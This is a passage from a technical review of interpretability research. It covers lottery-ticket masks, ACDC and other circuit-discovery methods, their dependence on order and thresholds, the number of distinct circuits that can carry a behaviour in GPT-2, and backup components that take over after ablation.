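| Rearranged mask in the new network | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| Unchanged mask in the new network | 88.7% | 71.1% |

Rearranging the mask recovered about 30% of the accuracy lost in the move. The gap narrowed in wider networks, where neurons are easier to match, but remained substantial on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Neuron order therefore explains part of the difference between tickets, and a better matching method might show that it explains more.

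The mask also leaves out whether each weight is positive or negative. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) transferred both the mask and the signs of the trained weights to networks with new random values. With a change to the training of the network that supplied the mask, the new networks became about as accurate as full ones. The mask alone may therefore not fully describe what makes a ticket work.

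In some networks, the exact choice of weights matters little. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, shuffled masks within each layer, keeping the number of weights per layer the same. Two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, trained with the shuffled masks to accuracy comparable to the winning ticket's, though still lower. Shuffling across the whole network, which changes how many weights each layer keeps, removed the advantage. A vision transformer needed both the original mask and the original starting weights.

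*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) found that different pruning methods, apart from random pruning, kept similar proportions of weights in each layer. If those proportions mostly determine whether a mask is adequate, the number of adequate masks is enormous. For example, there are about 10¹⁴¹⁰ ways to keep 1,000 weights in a layer of 10,000.

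How many subnetworks count as winning tickets depends on how much accuracy loss is tolerated. Frankle and colleagues required accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's. In VGG-16, random masks met this standard only when more than 16.8% of the weights remained, while iterative magnitude pruning met it down to 1.2%. For ResNet-20, the corresponding limits were 80% and 13.4%. A network can therefore have a vast number of tickets under mild pruning and far fewer under severe pruning.

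*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) gives a possible reason why the choice still matters. It studied small networks in which researchers could identify the pattern of weights that encodes each feature. A ticket and a random mask of the same size started with the same number of near-matches to these patterns, but the ticket's were more often where features later formed. Among the places that ended up encoding a feature, 69% already had a near-match in the ticket, compared with 55% in the random mask.

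### Retrained tickets and frozen subnetworks

Because retraining changes the weights, finding many tickets shows only that many subnetworks can learn a task, not that the full network uses them all.

The usual criterion for a winning ticket is also accuracy, so two tickets can both meet it and still make different predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Adnan and colleagues, networks from separate pruning procedures made different predictions on 9.3% of test images on average, even though each was about 91% accurate. When the same ticket was retrained several times, the resulting networks differed on only 3.5%. This fits earlier work they cite, which suggests that a ticket largely relearns the solution of the pruned network it came from. But that pruned network has already been retrained several times, so its solution may differ from that of the original full network.

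Some subnetworks of a network with random weights perform well without any weight training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes one in a Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The search for it only chose which weights to keep. Proofs also show that a sufficiently large random network contains a close approximation to any smaller network, because so many subsets of its weights have nearly equal sums. The random network only has to be twice as deep as the smaller one and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the smaller one's size.

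The full random network can't classify the images, so it has no classification ability for the subnetwork to explain. Restoring the removed weights destroys the subnetwork's ability, so the accuracy criterion is not monotone. The search built the classifier by choosing which weights to keep. A flexible enough search could do the same inside a trained network, so finding a subset that performs a task does not prove that the full network relies on that subset.

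Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Lottery Jackpots Exist in Pre-trained Models*, searched trained networks for subnetworks without changing the weights, which is closer to circuit discovery. In VGGNet-19, they found a subnetwork with 10% of the weights that was as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the full network, although the two may not give the same answer on every image.

They also compared the searched masks with masks that simply kept the largest weights. In ResNet-50, with 90% of the weights removed, the two kinds of mask agreed on more than 95% of positions. But this measure counts weights that both masks remove, so even two random masks would agree on 82%. Agreement of 95% means that the masks share 75% of the weights they keep, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6. Keeping the largest weights without retraining still performs badly at such high levels of pruning, while the searched mask reached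 over 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

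## Does circuit discovery return a different circuit when the order changes?

ACDC allows a cleaner test of removal order than lottery-ticket pruning does, because it never retrains the model. With the prompts, settings and order fixed, it returns the same circuit every time. When researchers changed only the order in which ACDC tested attention heads, about half the edges of a typical IOI circuit appeared in every run.

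### How ACDC builds a circuit

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. The researcher supplies prompts that call for the behaviour and matched prompts that do not, such as IOI sentences with three different names. Conmy and colleagues give the procedure as follows:

1. Run the model on the matched prompts and store the value that every edge carries.
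2. Start with every edge on, at the output node.
3. Choose an edge that enters this node and replace its value with the stored one. Edges already discarded also keep their stored values.
4. Run the model on the original prompts and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, discard the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
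5. After testing every edge that enters the node, move to an earlier node, and continue back to the input.

If G is the full model, H is the current circuit and H′ is the same circuit without the edge, ACDC discards the edge when:

D(G ‖ H′) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Once a head has no outgoing edges left, nothing it computes can reach the output, so ACDC discards all its incoming edges too. One early removal can therefore affect which of many other edges remain. Suppose that either of two late heads, X and Y, can do the same job alone, and that each reads from a different set of five earlier heads. If ACDC tests X's outgoing edge first, it discards that edge and later the five that feed X. If it tests Y's first, it discards Y's six edges instead.

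### Which parts of the order are arbitrary

The flow of information between layers fixes the general direction of the sweep, but not the order within a layer. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the model adds their outputs, so renumbering them, along with their weights, would leave every prediction unchanged. But ACDC would then test them in a different order. There are about 479 million ways to order the heads in one layer, and about 10¹⁰⁴ combinations of these orders for all 12 layers.

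The search could also visit the edges entering a node in any order, because the node receives their sum. Conmy and colleagues start with edges from later layers. Some versions of the graph give each head separate query, key and value inputs, and nothing determines which of these should come first.

Conmy and colleagues describe testing heads from the highest number to the lowest, whereas Chen and colleagues describe the opposite order as the default. Conmy and colleagues did start from the lowest number in one task, which required a two-layer model to continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They found that this order was important for getting better results. The order can therefore affect how good a circuit is as well as which edges it contains. The numbers have no meaning, so there is no reason to expect the same order to work best in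 another model.

### A threshold on each step

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total rise. If 100 removals each raise the divergence by 0.003, a threshold of 0.00398 allows all of them, and the total rise is 0.3.

In the IOI run with a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC removed 32,480 of 32,923 edges and kept 443. Each removal must raise the divergence by less than the threshold, so the rule guarantees only that the final divergence is below 32,480 × 0.00398, or about 129. This bound is too loose to be useful, because even a model that gave all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

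Real runs do much better than this, since most removals have almost no effect and some reduce the divergence. But the total divergence can still be far above the threshold. Conmy and colleagues used a threshold of 0.005 on a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The final circuit had 258 of 1,377 edges and a divergence of 0.33, 66 times the threshold.

Applying a threshold to each removal can also make the circuit depend on the order, even without backup components. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose ten edges each contribute 0.1 to a score, and the divergence equals the square of the total contribution removed. The first removal then adds 0.01 to the divergence, the second 0.03, the third 0.05 and the fourth 0.07. With a threshold of 0.06, ACDC removes whichever three edges it tests first and keeps the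 other seven. There are 120 possible circuits, all with a divergence of 0.09.

A limit of 0.06 on the total would allow only two removals, and the order would still determine which two. But the criterion would then be a fixed test of a set, as in the earlier definition of greedy removal. ACDC's test also depends on how the set was reached, so the guarantees for monotone criteria do not directly apply to it. However, ACDC starts at the output, so under a total limit, removals there could use up the whole allowance. It would then have to keep every edge earlier in the network whose removal did any further harm.

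The measure of performance also matters. Some researchers use the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and require the circuit to match the full model's value. A circuit can overshoot this target. Suppose the target is 3.5 and a head contributes 0.5. If the circuit's logit difference is 4.5 when ACDC tests the head, ACDC removes the head because doing so brings the value closer to the target. It keeps the head if the value is 3, since removal would lower it to 2.5, further from the target.

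Conmy and colleagues report that the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run of an early version of their algorithm, and that this variation made the result depend more on the order. KL divergence avoids this problem because its lowest possible value is zero, which indicates a perfect match.

### OR gates and AND gates

Two small gates show which edges survive under each order. Let x and y be the outputs of two heads, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and let ReLU replace negative numbers with zero. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one head is on, and ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are on.

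Conmy and colleagues built the OR gate into a one-layer transformer and found that ACDC recovers only one of the gate's two inputs, the one ACDC tests last. They say that many easy fixes exist, but that future work should prioritize explaining real language models, where it is less clear which improvements would help most.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended the analysis to AND gates and to ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum. They also compared two directions of patching:

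- Noising, which ACDC uses, starts with the model running normally and switches edges off. It keeps an edge if switching it off changes the output.
- Denoising starts with every edge carrying its value from the matched prompt and switches edges on. It keeps an edge if switching it on changes the output.

| Gate | Direction | Kept if x comes first | Kept if y comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Noising | y | x |
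| OR | Denoising | x and y | x and y |
| AND | Noising | x and y | x and y |
| AND | Denoising | y | x |
| ADDER | Either | x and y | x and y |

For the AND gate under denoising, switching x on has no effect because y is still off, so the search discards x and leaves it on. Switching y on then produces the output, so the search keeps y.

Switching from noising to denoising therefore moves the order dependence from OR gates to AND gates, because sufficient sets and blocking sets are dual. With noising, the search is for a minimal set that is enough to produce the behaviour, and an OR gate has two such sets. An AND gate has two minimal sets whose absence is enough to prevent the behaviour, which is the kind of set sought in denoising.

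Chen, Yang and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, the OR edges entering a head nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect the repeated name, while the AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. With ACDC the three types were about equally common, so order-dependent choices may affect a substantial share of the circuit.

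However, the labels can also depend on the order. For an AND gate, noising finds both inputs, but denoising finds only the one it tests last. That input is then labeled ADDER, and the other is labeled AND. The ten-edge example above is an ADDER gate, but noising keeps only seven of its edges. The claim that both directions recover whole ADDER gates assumes that every input's effect exceeds the threshold.

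Combining noising and denoising can also miss an alternative when gates feed into other gates. In the earlier five-component example, the behaviour needs a, together with either b or both c and d. Noising can return {a, b} and denoising can return {a}, so combining the results still leaves out c and d. Chen, Yang and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output.

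Their experiments suggest that the combination makes circuits more consistent. They extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, using both directions instead of noising alone reduced the average count by about 22 with ACDC and 90 with Edge Pruning. The ACDC reduction is small relative to the size of the circuits. They report only the reductions, so it is unclear how much disagreement remained.

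### Shuffling the attention heads

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of order by running ACDC on IOI with a threshold of 0.00398 and changing only the order of the heads within each layer, which they shuffled.

| | Interchange ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in an average circuit | 353 | 2,195 |
| Edges in every circuit | 174 | 302 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 608 | 6,951 |
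| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.5% |

The edges common to every run make up 49% of an average circuit with interchange ablation, but only 14% with zero ablation. One possible reason is that zero ablation also removes information shared by all the prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then has to produce that information too, and there may be more sets of edges that can do this larger task.

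The paper does not give the number of runs, which makes these totals harder to interpret because each additional run can only shrink the set of edges common to all circuits and enlarge the set found in at least one. The zero-ablation figures imply at least four runs, since each circuit has about 1,893 edges outside the common 302, and three circuits could not reach a total of 6,951.

With interchange ablation, 434 edges appeared in some circuits but not all, and an average circuit contained 179 of them, so these edges appeared in about 41% of runs on average. With zero ablation, the figure is 28%. These percentages do not depend on the number of runs. If the edges appeared independently and with equal probability, the circuits from two runs would have a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.54 with interchange ablation and 0.24 with zero ablation.

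The experiment shows order dependence, because nothing else changed. The full effect may be larger, since the shuffling did not change the order of the layers or of the MLPs relative to the heads.

This is weaker evidence that the model contains several equally good circuits. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that the full model got right, but the circuits failed on about one in 11 of them with interchange ablation and one in eight with zero ablation. Guessing between the two names would score 50%. The average circuit of either kind would fail a 95% accuracy requirement.

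The paper also reports only average accuracy for these circuits, and ACDC's threshold does not ensure that every order ends with the same total error, so some of the circuits may have been better than others. Stronger evidence would be two orders that give different circuits, both within the same fixed error limit and with no removable edges.

Changing the prompts can have a similar effect to changing the order. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits differed between groups, and also between repeated extractions within the same group. The researchers suggest that greedy removal keeps some redundant edges and drops others, and that small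 differences in the inputs can change which ones it keeps.

### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all the edges at once and keeps the top k, so it has no removal order. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give an edge's score as an estimate of how much a performance measure L would change if the edge carried its value from the matched prompt:

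score = (matched value − original value) · ∂L/∂(edge value)

The derivative is the slope of L at the original value. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run are enough to score every edge.

This estimate fails on an OR gate. When both heads are on, a small reduction in either one has no effect, so the slope is zero and EAP finds neither input. ACDC would keep one of them. EAP gives the same answer every time, but that answer is incomplete for the same reason that removing one component at a time from the full system misses backups.

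EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the slope at several points between the matched input and the original one. Suppose both heads in the toy gates rise together from 0 to 1. The OR gate's output rises during the first half and then stays flat, while the AND gate's output stays flat during the first half and then rises. In both gates, the average slope for each head is 0.5. According to Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

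EAP-IG therefore detects both inputs in both gates, but gives the same scores whether the inputs are alternatives or both necessary. Averaging over orders in Data Shapley has the same drawback. The two inputs also get exactly equal scores, so if k leaves room for only one of them, the program has to break the tie, perhaps by the numbering of the heads, and the circuit again depends on an arbitrary order.

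Exact ties are probably rare in a real model, but near-ties are enough to make the result sensitive to the prompts. Chen and colleagues ran EAP on sets of IOI prompts that differed only in the names. The circuits differed, and their overlap fell as k increased. This is probably because a few edges score clearly higher than the rest, while scores further down the ranking are so close that changing the names reorders the edges.

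Atkinson and Prakash report that EAP did better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had already described, but Chen and colleagues found that EAP's circuits performed the IOI task much worse than ACDC's with the same number of edges. These tests can disagree because a circuit can contain the expected edges and still lack something it needs to work. Atkinson and Prakash also note that running EAP before ACDC works better, but the result can then depend on the removal order again.

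### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning has no removal order because it trains adjustable switches for all the edges together. The final circuit can instead depend on the switches' starting values and on the random noise that the program adds to them at each training step.

In an OR gate, this method keeps one input, as ACDC does, because the circuit would fail with neither and have an unnecessary edge with both. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the starting values determine which input the method keeps.

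The result also depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Edge Pruning normally uses KL divergence. Chen and colleagues compared this with a cross-entropy loss, which scores only the task's answer instead of every possible next token. They repeated the search with different random seeds but do not say how many.

| Task and loss | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average edges | Average accuracy |
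|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |
| IOI, cross-entropy | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Python documentation, KL divergence | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Python documentation, cross-entropy | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.75% |

With cross-entropy, the circuits were smaller and more accurate but had much less in common. The earlier argument about near-equal sums predicts this, because matching the probabilities of 50,257 tokens is a much stricter criterion than favouring the right name.

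Some of the edges shared under KL divergence may be there to reproduce the probabilities of words unrelated to the task, so the higher overlap does not show that the search has found the only circuit for choosing the right name. KL divergence is better for explaining the model's whole prediction, but it can make the circuit for choosing between two names look closer to unique than it is.

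## How many different circuits can carry one behaviour?

Repeating a search in different orders or from different starting points can show that a model contains more than one circuit for a behaviour, but not how many. Counting them exactly requires testing every subset, which is feasible only in tiny networks or for a few components of a larger one.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logic functions such as exclusive-or. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and called it perfect if it always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to read each perfect circuit as a diagram of logic gates, by matching each neuron's values to a gate such as AND or OR.

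In one exclusive-or network, 85 circuits were perfect. They had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons whose values matched its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 matches, with at least one for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. These counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

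However, not all perfect circuits are minimal. If a neuron does nothing, the circuits with and without it both count as perfect. The exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues has 16 sufficient sets but only five minimal ones, so the 85 perfect circuits may contain far fewer than 85 minimal sets. The number of interpretations also rises partly because a larger circuit has more neurons to label, and two interpretations can differ in only one neuron's label.

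Spare capacity seems to explain much of the growth. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell with each added function, up to about four. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports more equivalent circuits in wider networks and on simpler tasks. On the simplest tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with many redundant circuits, so many circuits need not mean many different pathways. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly related to uniqueness.

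A language model is much larger than these networks, but it is also trained to do much more, so the two trends have opposite effects. A slightly larger example suggests that size does not remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers, which had ten neurons. They did not count circuits in the earlier layers, but if those layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

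### Every subset of 12 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of a small group of neurons in real language models. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted the study. A model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but switched to "Simba" when Goodfire removed 18 neurons. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether a different set would have the same effect.

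Yavuz tested three models with one to two billion parameters on questions that take two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counts as flipped if the model then scores the intermediate answer, Simba, above the correct one. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

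Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure them all. The table shows how few neurons were enough to flip the answer, and how often two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped it.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping subset for each question | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
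| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the correct answer's score minus the intermediate answer's. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This comparison is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen3, and the questions differ in other ways.

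Simple arithmetic would predict such a link, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is just under 3, any three neurons flip the answer, and the 12 can be divided into four disjoint groups of three. If the margin is just under 7, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two. The neurons are the same in both cases, so whether the explanation looks unique depends on how close the model was to changing its answer.

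These results are about flipping subsets, which are different from circuits. Replacing a flipping subset stops the model from giving the correct answer, so the subset resembles a blocking set. Disjoint blocking sets can exist even when there is only one circuit. An AND gate, for example, needs both inputs to be on, so switching off either one turns off the output. Yavuz's disjoint subsets therefore show that there are several ways to change an answer, but not that several circuits can produce it.

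The counts also depend on the choice of 12 neurons, since other neurons in the model might flip the answer too. Yavuz identified disjoint subsets from the scores, without checking what the model would write. On the *Lion King* question, Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons in Qwen3. All four made the model write "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons.

Many minimal sets can come from neurons that carry no information about the question. In a separate test with capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller model lowered the margin by 27%. Depending on the question, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets of these neurons produced at least half of that effect. But giving the neurons their values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. Their output was nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model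 relies on.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Nobody can count the circuits in a whole language model, but a search can look for ones that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues did this with DiscoGP, a method that learns an on-off switch for every edge, much as Edge Pruning does. It uses zero ablation, so a circuit has to work with nothing coming from the rest of the model. They trained the switches to minimise:

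L = L_fidelity + λₛL_sparsity + λ_cL_complete + λₒL_overlap

The first term is low when the circuit does the task, the second when it has few edges, and the third when the rest of the model cannot do the task without it. The λ values set how much each of the last three terms matters. The overlap term is new. If R is the set of edges in an earlier circuit and pₑ is roughly the probability that the new circuit keeps edge e, then:

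L_overlap = (sum of pₑ over the edges in R) / (total number of edges)

Reusing an edge therefore costs something, but the search can still keep it if the circuit works much worse without it.

For IOI, the search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, both with perfect accuracy. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starts overlapped by 0.185, so just rerunning the search made the circuits look much more alike than they had to be. On six grammar tasks, a combined grammar set and the Python documentation task, the penalised pairs overlapped by 0.05 to 0.11, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

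The two IOI circuits look more similar when compared by attention heads and MLP layers instead of edges. They use 68% and 73% of these units, with an overlap of 0.64. Random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54, so this is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism either. But it shows that the circuits differ mainly in how they connect the units, as Chen and colleagues point out. Whether a model has two separate circuits for a task therefore depends on what counts as a component.

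### Twenty circuits and the edges they share

Chen and colleagues then repeated the IOI search 20 times, with and without the penalty.

| | Random starts only | With the overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in an average circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Average accuracy of the model without the circuit | 45.6% | 45.9% |

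They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core, because only 11 of the 7,382 edges found in at least one circuit (0.15%) appear in all of them. But this percentage can never rise as runs are added, since each new circuit can only shrink the set of shared edges and enlarge the total. It would become tiny even if every circuit contained the same essential edges plus a different selection of optional ones.

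The 20 penalised circuits shared 11 edges, far more than chance would produce, even though the search penalised reuse. Three random circuits of 929 edges would share fewer than one edge on average, and 20 would almost certainly share none. The number of shared edges fell to 11 at the sixteenth circuit and stayed there for the last four. The other tasks had between nine and 37 edges common to all 20 penalised circuits.

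The 11 shared IOI edges were over 90% accurate by themselves, so the other 918 or so edges in an average circuit raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Jaccard overlap gives every edge the same weight, so it mostly reflects these less important edges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra edges may be noise.

Whether the 20 circuits are evidence of non-uniqueness therefore depends on the required accuracy. At a cut-off of 90%, the 11 shared edges are sufficient, so all 20 circuits contain the same small sufficient set. At a stricter cut-off that every circuit passes but no subset of the shared edges does, the circuits must contain at least two different minimal sets. If there were only one, every circuit would contain it, so it would consist only of shared edges. GPT-2 may therefore have one small core that gets most sentences right and many ways to handle the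 rest.

A shared core may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each example of a task and found that these circuits shared many components. Switching off the shared components reduced accuracy more than switching off a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped substantially, because they contained mostly the same MLP layers. GPT-2 may likewise need some of the 11 IOI edges for almost any task. Looking for these edges in circuits for unrelated tasks would help settle this.

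### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues searched every subset of the 11 edges for the smallest one that could still do the task. They found the three-edge path mentioned earlier, which goes through attention head 7 in layer 10. With everything else set to zero, this path chose the right name in 86.7% of sentences.

This head is a surprising choice because Wang and colleagues had found that it lowers the score of whichever name it attends to, which in the full model is mainly the correct one. They call it a negative name mover and suggest that it may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

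A likely explanation is that the head behaves differently when it is isolated. The three-edge circuit supplies the information that the head copies but not the information that determines which words it attends to, so the head should weight every earlier word equally. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice and Mary once. A head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower John's more, which leaves Mary ahead. The circuit could then get the right answer by counting names, even though the full model uses the same head differently.

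Other results make the three edges look essential. Removing them from the penalised circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. When Chen and colleagues barred DiscoGP from using them, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

They nevertheless argue that the edges are not essential. One of their two reasons is that removing any one of the three from the full model has almost no effect. But removing any two makes the model fail, so it does need the edges as a group. The result is also odd, because removing one edge should be enough to break the path, and removing a second should make little further difference. The edges may also affect the model in ways other than through this path, and the experiment is worth repeating.

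Their other reason is that separate searches on the two sentence templates found accurate circuits without the three edges. However, a single template is an easier task, because the answer is always the first name in one template and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore score 100% on one template by always outputting the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated. Running each circuit on the other template would show whether it uses this shortcut. Without that test, the result does not rule out a core that is necessary for the full task.

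### Do the circuits work side by side?

Chen and colleagues describe their circuits as alternatives that are all active when the model runs normally. Wang and colleagues had earlier considered a simple case in which two identical circuits run in parallel and either one is enough. A faithfulness test would accept a description that included only one of them. To detect the omission, Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test, which removes the same components from the described circuit and from the full model and compares how well the two perform. If the description includes only one circuit and the test removes all of it, nothing is left of the description, but the full model still works because it has the other circuit.

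The two IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues, however, cannot take over from each other. Switching off the first circuit's 1,158 edges leaves 1,193 (93%) of the second's 1,289 edges, but the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%. Switching off the second leaves 92% of the first, and accuracy falls to 45.8%. If either circuit could replace the other, these scores should be close to 100%.

There are at least two possible explanations. Both circuits may depend on some of the 96 edges they share, so that removing either circuit disables the other. Alternatively, the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. With only the first circuit off, about 30,000 other edges are still on, and they may interfere. Switching off only the 1,062 edges unique to the first circuit could distinguish these explanations, because it would leave the second circuit complete. If the model recovered,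 the shared edges would explain the failure, and if it did not, interference would be more likely.

The search also makes this outcome more likely, because its completeness term rewards circuits whose removal disables the model. DiscoGP may therefore include edges mainly because removing them damages the model. The low scores show that each circuit contains something the model needs, but not that it contains the model's whole method for the task.

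The hand-built circuit did not fully pass the completeness test either. Wang and colleagues found no large differences between the circuit and the model when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads from both. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would produce the largest difference, the circuit's score gap between the two names differed from the model's by up to 3.09. That gap is 3.56 in the intact model. Although the circuit behaves like the model when both are intact, removing the same heads from both can make them behave very differently.

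### What the theorem assumes

In addition to these experiments, Chen and colleagues offer the proof mentioned earlier that low-overlap circuits exist. They call its assumptions mild, but those assumptions do much of the work:

- Each edge adds a fixed contribution to the output, and the contributions simply add up. This leaves out the normalisation layers and treats the rest of the network as approximately linear.
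- The full model prefers its chosen answer by at least some margin γ on every prompt.
- Removing edges changes each output score by less than γ/2, so the answer stays the same.
- There are two sets of edges with little overlap whose total contributions nearly match.

The third assumption already makes the circuits faithful, and the fourth is that two different ones exist. The main theorem therefore shows little more than that both sets are valid circuits if they exist.

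The earlier argument about near-equal sums is meant to show that matching sets exist, because two circuits must share a cell if there are more circuits than cells. It guarantees a matching pair with little overlap only if some cell contains too many circuits for all of them to be close variations of each other.

This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose each circuit has 1,000 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and the maximum overlap is 0.041, as in the IOI pair. Only about one circuit in 40 trillion overlaps a given circuit by more than that, so the argument works as long as there are fewer than about 40 trillion cells. If each output number can fall into ten ranges, 13 numbers give ten trillion cells, but 14 give 100 trillion, which is too many. The argument therefore covers at most 13 prompts with one score each, whereas circuit experiments usually use hundreds of prompts.

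Two circuits in the same cell are also guaranteed to agree only with each other. Both could differ from the full model, because the counting argument doesn't show that the full model's output is in that cell. The proof therefore shows how low-overlap circuits could arise, but the evidence that they exist in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

The experiments are less persuasive for Pythia-160M, the other model Chen and colleagues tested. Its 20 penalised IOI circuits shared 39 edges and were only about 80% accurate on average. Different circuits that make this many errors are weaker evidence that the model has several complete ways to do the task.

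### Backup components

Some alternatives become active only after damage. In the hand-built IOI circuit, three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they switched off all three, but the score gap between the names fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They selected the eight heads with the most influence after the damage and called them backup name movers. Four of these already behaved much like the original heads before the damage. The others behaved differently, and two of them, for example, copied both names equally.

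Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backups. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they switched off one attention layer, another often partly compensated for it. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

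Removing one component at a time tends to miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this by ranking the heads of GPT-2 small in two ways and checking where the eight known backups appeared. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup above a random other head with a probability of 0.60, only slightly better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main name movers were removed gave a probability of 0.94.

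A model can recover from damage without a backup taking over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the recovery to layer normalisation, which rescales a model's combined signal to a standard size. If removing one head shrinks the combined signal, normalisation amplifies everything that is left, without any other component having to change what it does.

Components that normally oppose the answer can also produce an apparent recovery. The negative name movers lower the correct name's score, but they lower it less when the main name movers are turned off, so the score falls by less than the main name movers had been contributing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is already present in the undamaged model and identifies seven heads in the IOI task that behave this way.

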